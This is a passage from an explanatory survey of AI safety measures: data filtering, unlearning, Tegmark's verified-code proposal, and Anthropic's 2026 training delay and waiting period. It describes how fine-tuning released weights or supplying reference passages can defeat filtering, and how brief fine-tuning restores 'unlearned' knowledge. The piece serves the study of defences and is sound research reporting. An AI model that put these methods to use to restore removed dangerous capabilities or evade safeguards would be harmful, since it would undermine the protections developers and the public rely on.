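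The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on other subjects, but on the harder of two tests of the filtered-out biology they did no better than guessing. Someone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it, or train it further, and a few hundred steps of this are usually enough to defeat safeguards added after training. But the filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. The researchers point out that 10,000 steps is not a lot for a determined attacker, but good text to train on may be expensive to collect.

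Filtering training data works less well when a model can look things up. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it successfully. Another safeguard made the models worse at using such passages, but no defence in the study withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of AI safety methods, likewise warns that a model can find online what its developers kept out of its training.

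O'Brien and colleagues note that this weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could train a model without the dangerous knowledge, then connect the model to a database of that knowledge only when a trusted user needs it. The company could withdraw this access, much as it could withdraw internet access.

Filtering may work even better on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases about medicine from the training data, instead of whole documents, and tried to leave biology intact. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. The effect grew with model size, but they did not test whether the trend continues at the size of leading models,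 which are far larger.

Knowledge of psychology is much harder to filter out of training data than knowledge of pathogens. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing toxic text. A list of warning terms for psychology would have to include "wants", "thinks" and "afraid", so it would flag almost every novel.

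A model can also learn a capability from the small amount of relevant text that remains after filtering. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. A developer could remove Kahneman's book and most discussions of it, but the model would still learn to infer what people believe.

Code would be easier to filter out, but coding is one of the main things customers pay for.

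### Unlearning and released weights

Filtering training data can't help with a model that has already been trained, so researchers have tried unlearning, which changes the model to make it behave as if it had never seen certain data.

The results suggest that unlearning mostly hides information in a model without deleting it. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, made a small model unlearn a set of research abstracts and program code. One method lowered its accuracy on that material from 78.9 to 66.2 per cent, and a single round of fine-tuning on the same material brought it back to about 77 per cent. Fine-tuning on unrelated text also restored the lost ability, though more slowly. They found one case in which a model seemed to lose the chosen material permanently without losing much else, so lasting removal may be possible, but they consider it exceptionally difficult.

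Even completely removing some facts from a model may not remove a capability. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that a model can rebuild a dangerous skill from the harmless knowledge it keeps. A model that had forgotten one way to make a poison might work out another from ordinary chemistry. They think unlearning is better suited to deleting someone's personal data, where the developer knows exactly what to delete. Coding and understanding people are broad skills that don't correspond to a specific set of facts a developer could delete.

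A developer can retire a closed model and replace it with a filtered one, but nobody can recall every copy of a model once people have downloaded its weights. This is why O'Brien and colleagues wanted safeguards that would survive fine-tuning. Their method could make future open models safer, but models already downloaded will keep whatever capabilities they have.

### Turning what a network knows into verified code

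In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark has since proposed a way to benefit from powerful neural networks without deploying them. A network would learn a new algorithm, and AI would then rewrite it as ordinary software, with a mathematical proof that the software does what it should. If Yoshua Bengio invented a better way to fly a rocket to a space station, he says, people would ask him to write a program and then check it themselves, rather than put him on board to steer.

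A person writes a precise specification, and the AI writes both the program and a proof that the program meets it. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and Tegmark says a checker needs only about 300 lines of Python. People therefore wouldn't have to trust the AI or read its code.

In his group's tests, AI wrote a program and proved it correct 27 per cent of the time in the programming language Lean, 44 per cent in Rust and 82 per cent in Dafny. When a person had already written the program and the AI only had to supply the proof, it succeeded 96 per cent of the time, up from 68 per cent a year earlier. He expected all these figures to improve soon.

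The proposal needs an AI that is very good at writing code, the skill he had called the most dangerous to teach. This doesn't quite contradict his earlier warning, because the AI could work in isolation and the finished program would be unable to rewrite itself or manipulate anyone. In effect, the proposal is his earlier idea of narrow tools, except that a powerful general system would now make them.

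Two problems remain. Someone still has to train the powerful network and keep it contained while it writes the programs, and a proof shows only that a program meets its specification. An engineer can specify that a rocket must stay within a certain distance of its course, but nobody knows how to write a specification for giving a grieving person good advice.

Tegmark also assumes that a network can put most of what it has learned into code. He conjectures that more intelligent systems can extract a larger share of what they have learned, since cats can't write programs and people can write down some of what they know. But people recognise faces and catch balls without being able to explain how. If a network's most valuable skills are like that, companies will have a strong reason to deploy the network itself.

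### Anthropic's delay and the waiting period

Another approach leaves the capability in place but limits how people use it. For example, an operator can switch off internet access. In November 2026, Anthropic tried something similar with coding skill.

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by then, and is moving more than 100 people from work on capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards.

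Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment and said the period might get longer. The model can still write code during those two weeks, and Anthropic can use the time to test it.

The waiting period targets recursive self-improvement directly, because it lengthens the time between building a better model and using it to build the next one. Burtsev's model shows that the wait would do little at today's pace but could do much more in a rapid acceleration. In his example, where each six-month cycle multiplies gains by 1.5, an extra 14 days per cycle would lower the limit on yearly growth from 2.25-fold to about 2.1-fold. If a cycle took only a month, the same 14 days would lower it from about 130-fold to 28-fold.

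This calculation wrongly assumes that research stops during the wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) points out that researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. It uses a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project to estimate how long a wait would delay superintelligence. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the project's own median estimates for the automation of AI research and of nearly all white-collar work.

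| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Lifland's figures assume that companies keep up the wait throughout the acceleration. For the longer wait, he also assumes that it applies to every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. A company that decided for itself which models "advance the frontier" could wait much less often.

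The six-week delay to pre-training slows progress far less. Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asks whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway, which outsiders can't tell from the announcement.

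However, the delay was not mainly meant to slow progress. Six weeks of security work could be very valuable if it prevents the theft of the next model, even if that model is no less capable when it arrives. The estimate of two to three days doesn't count this benefit.

Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree more deeply about how much time people need. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues for slowing down so that work on risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says the right choices can make the risks very small, but that stopping altogether is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years, and that getting those years would probably require an agreement with China. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible.

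Competition limits what one company can do by itself. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies said that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of AI development. Amodei wants Congress to require a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

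Such a law would need inspectors, because a company could break the rule without anyone outside noticing. Anthropic already gives some outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have, and Amodei wants the law to require this of every frontier company. That would make the rule enforceable at the few companies that train the most advanced models, but it would be much harder to enforce against someone using rented computers to improve a capable open model they had downloaded.
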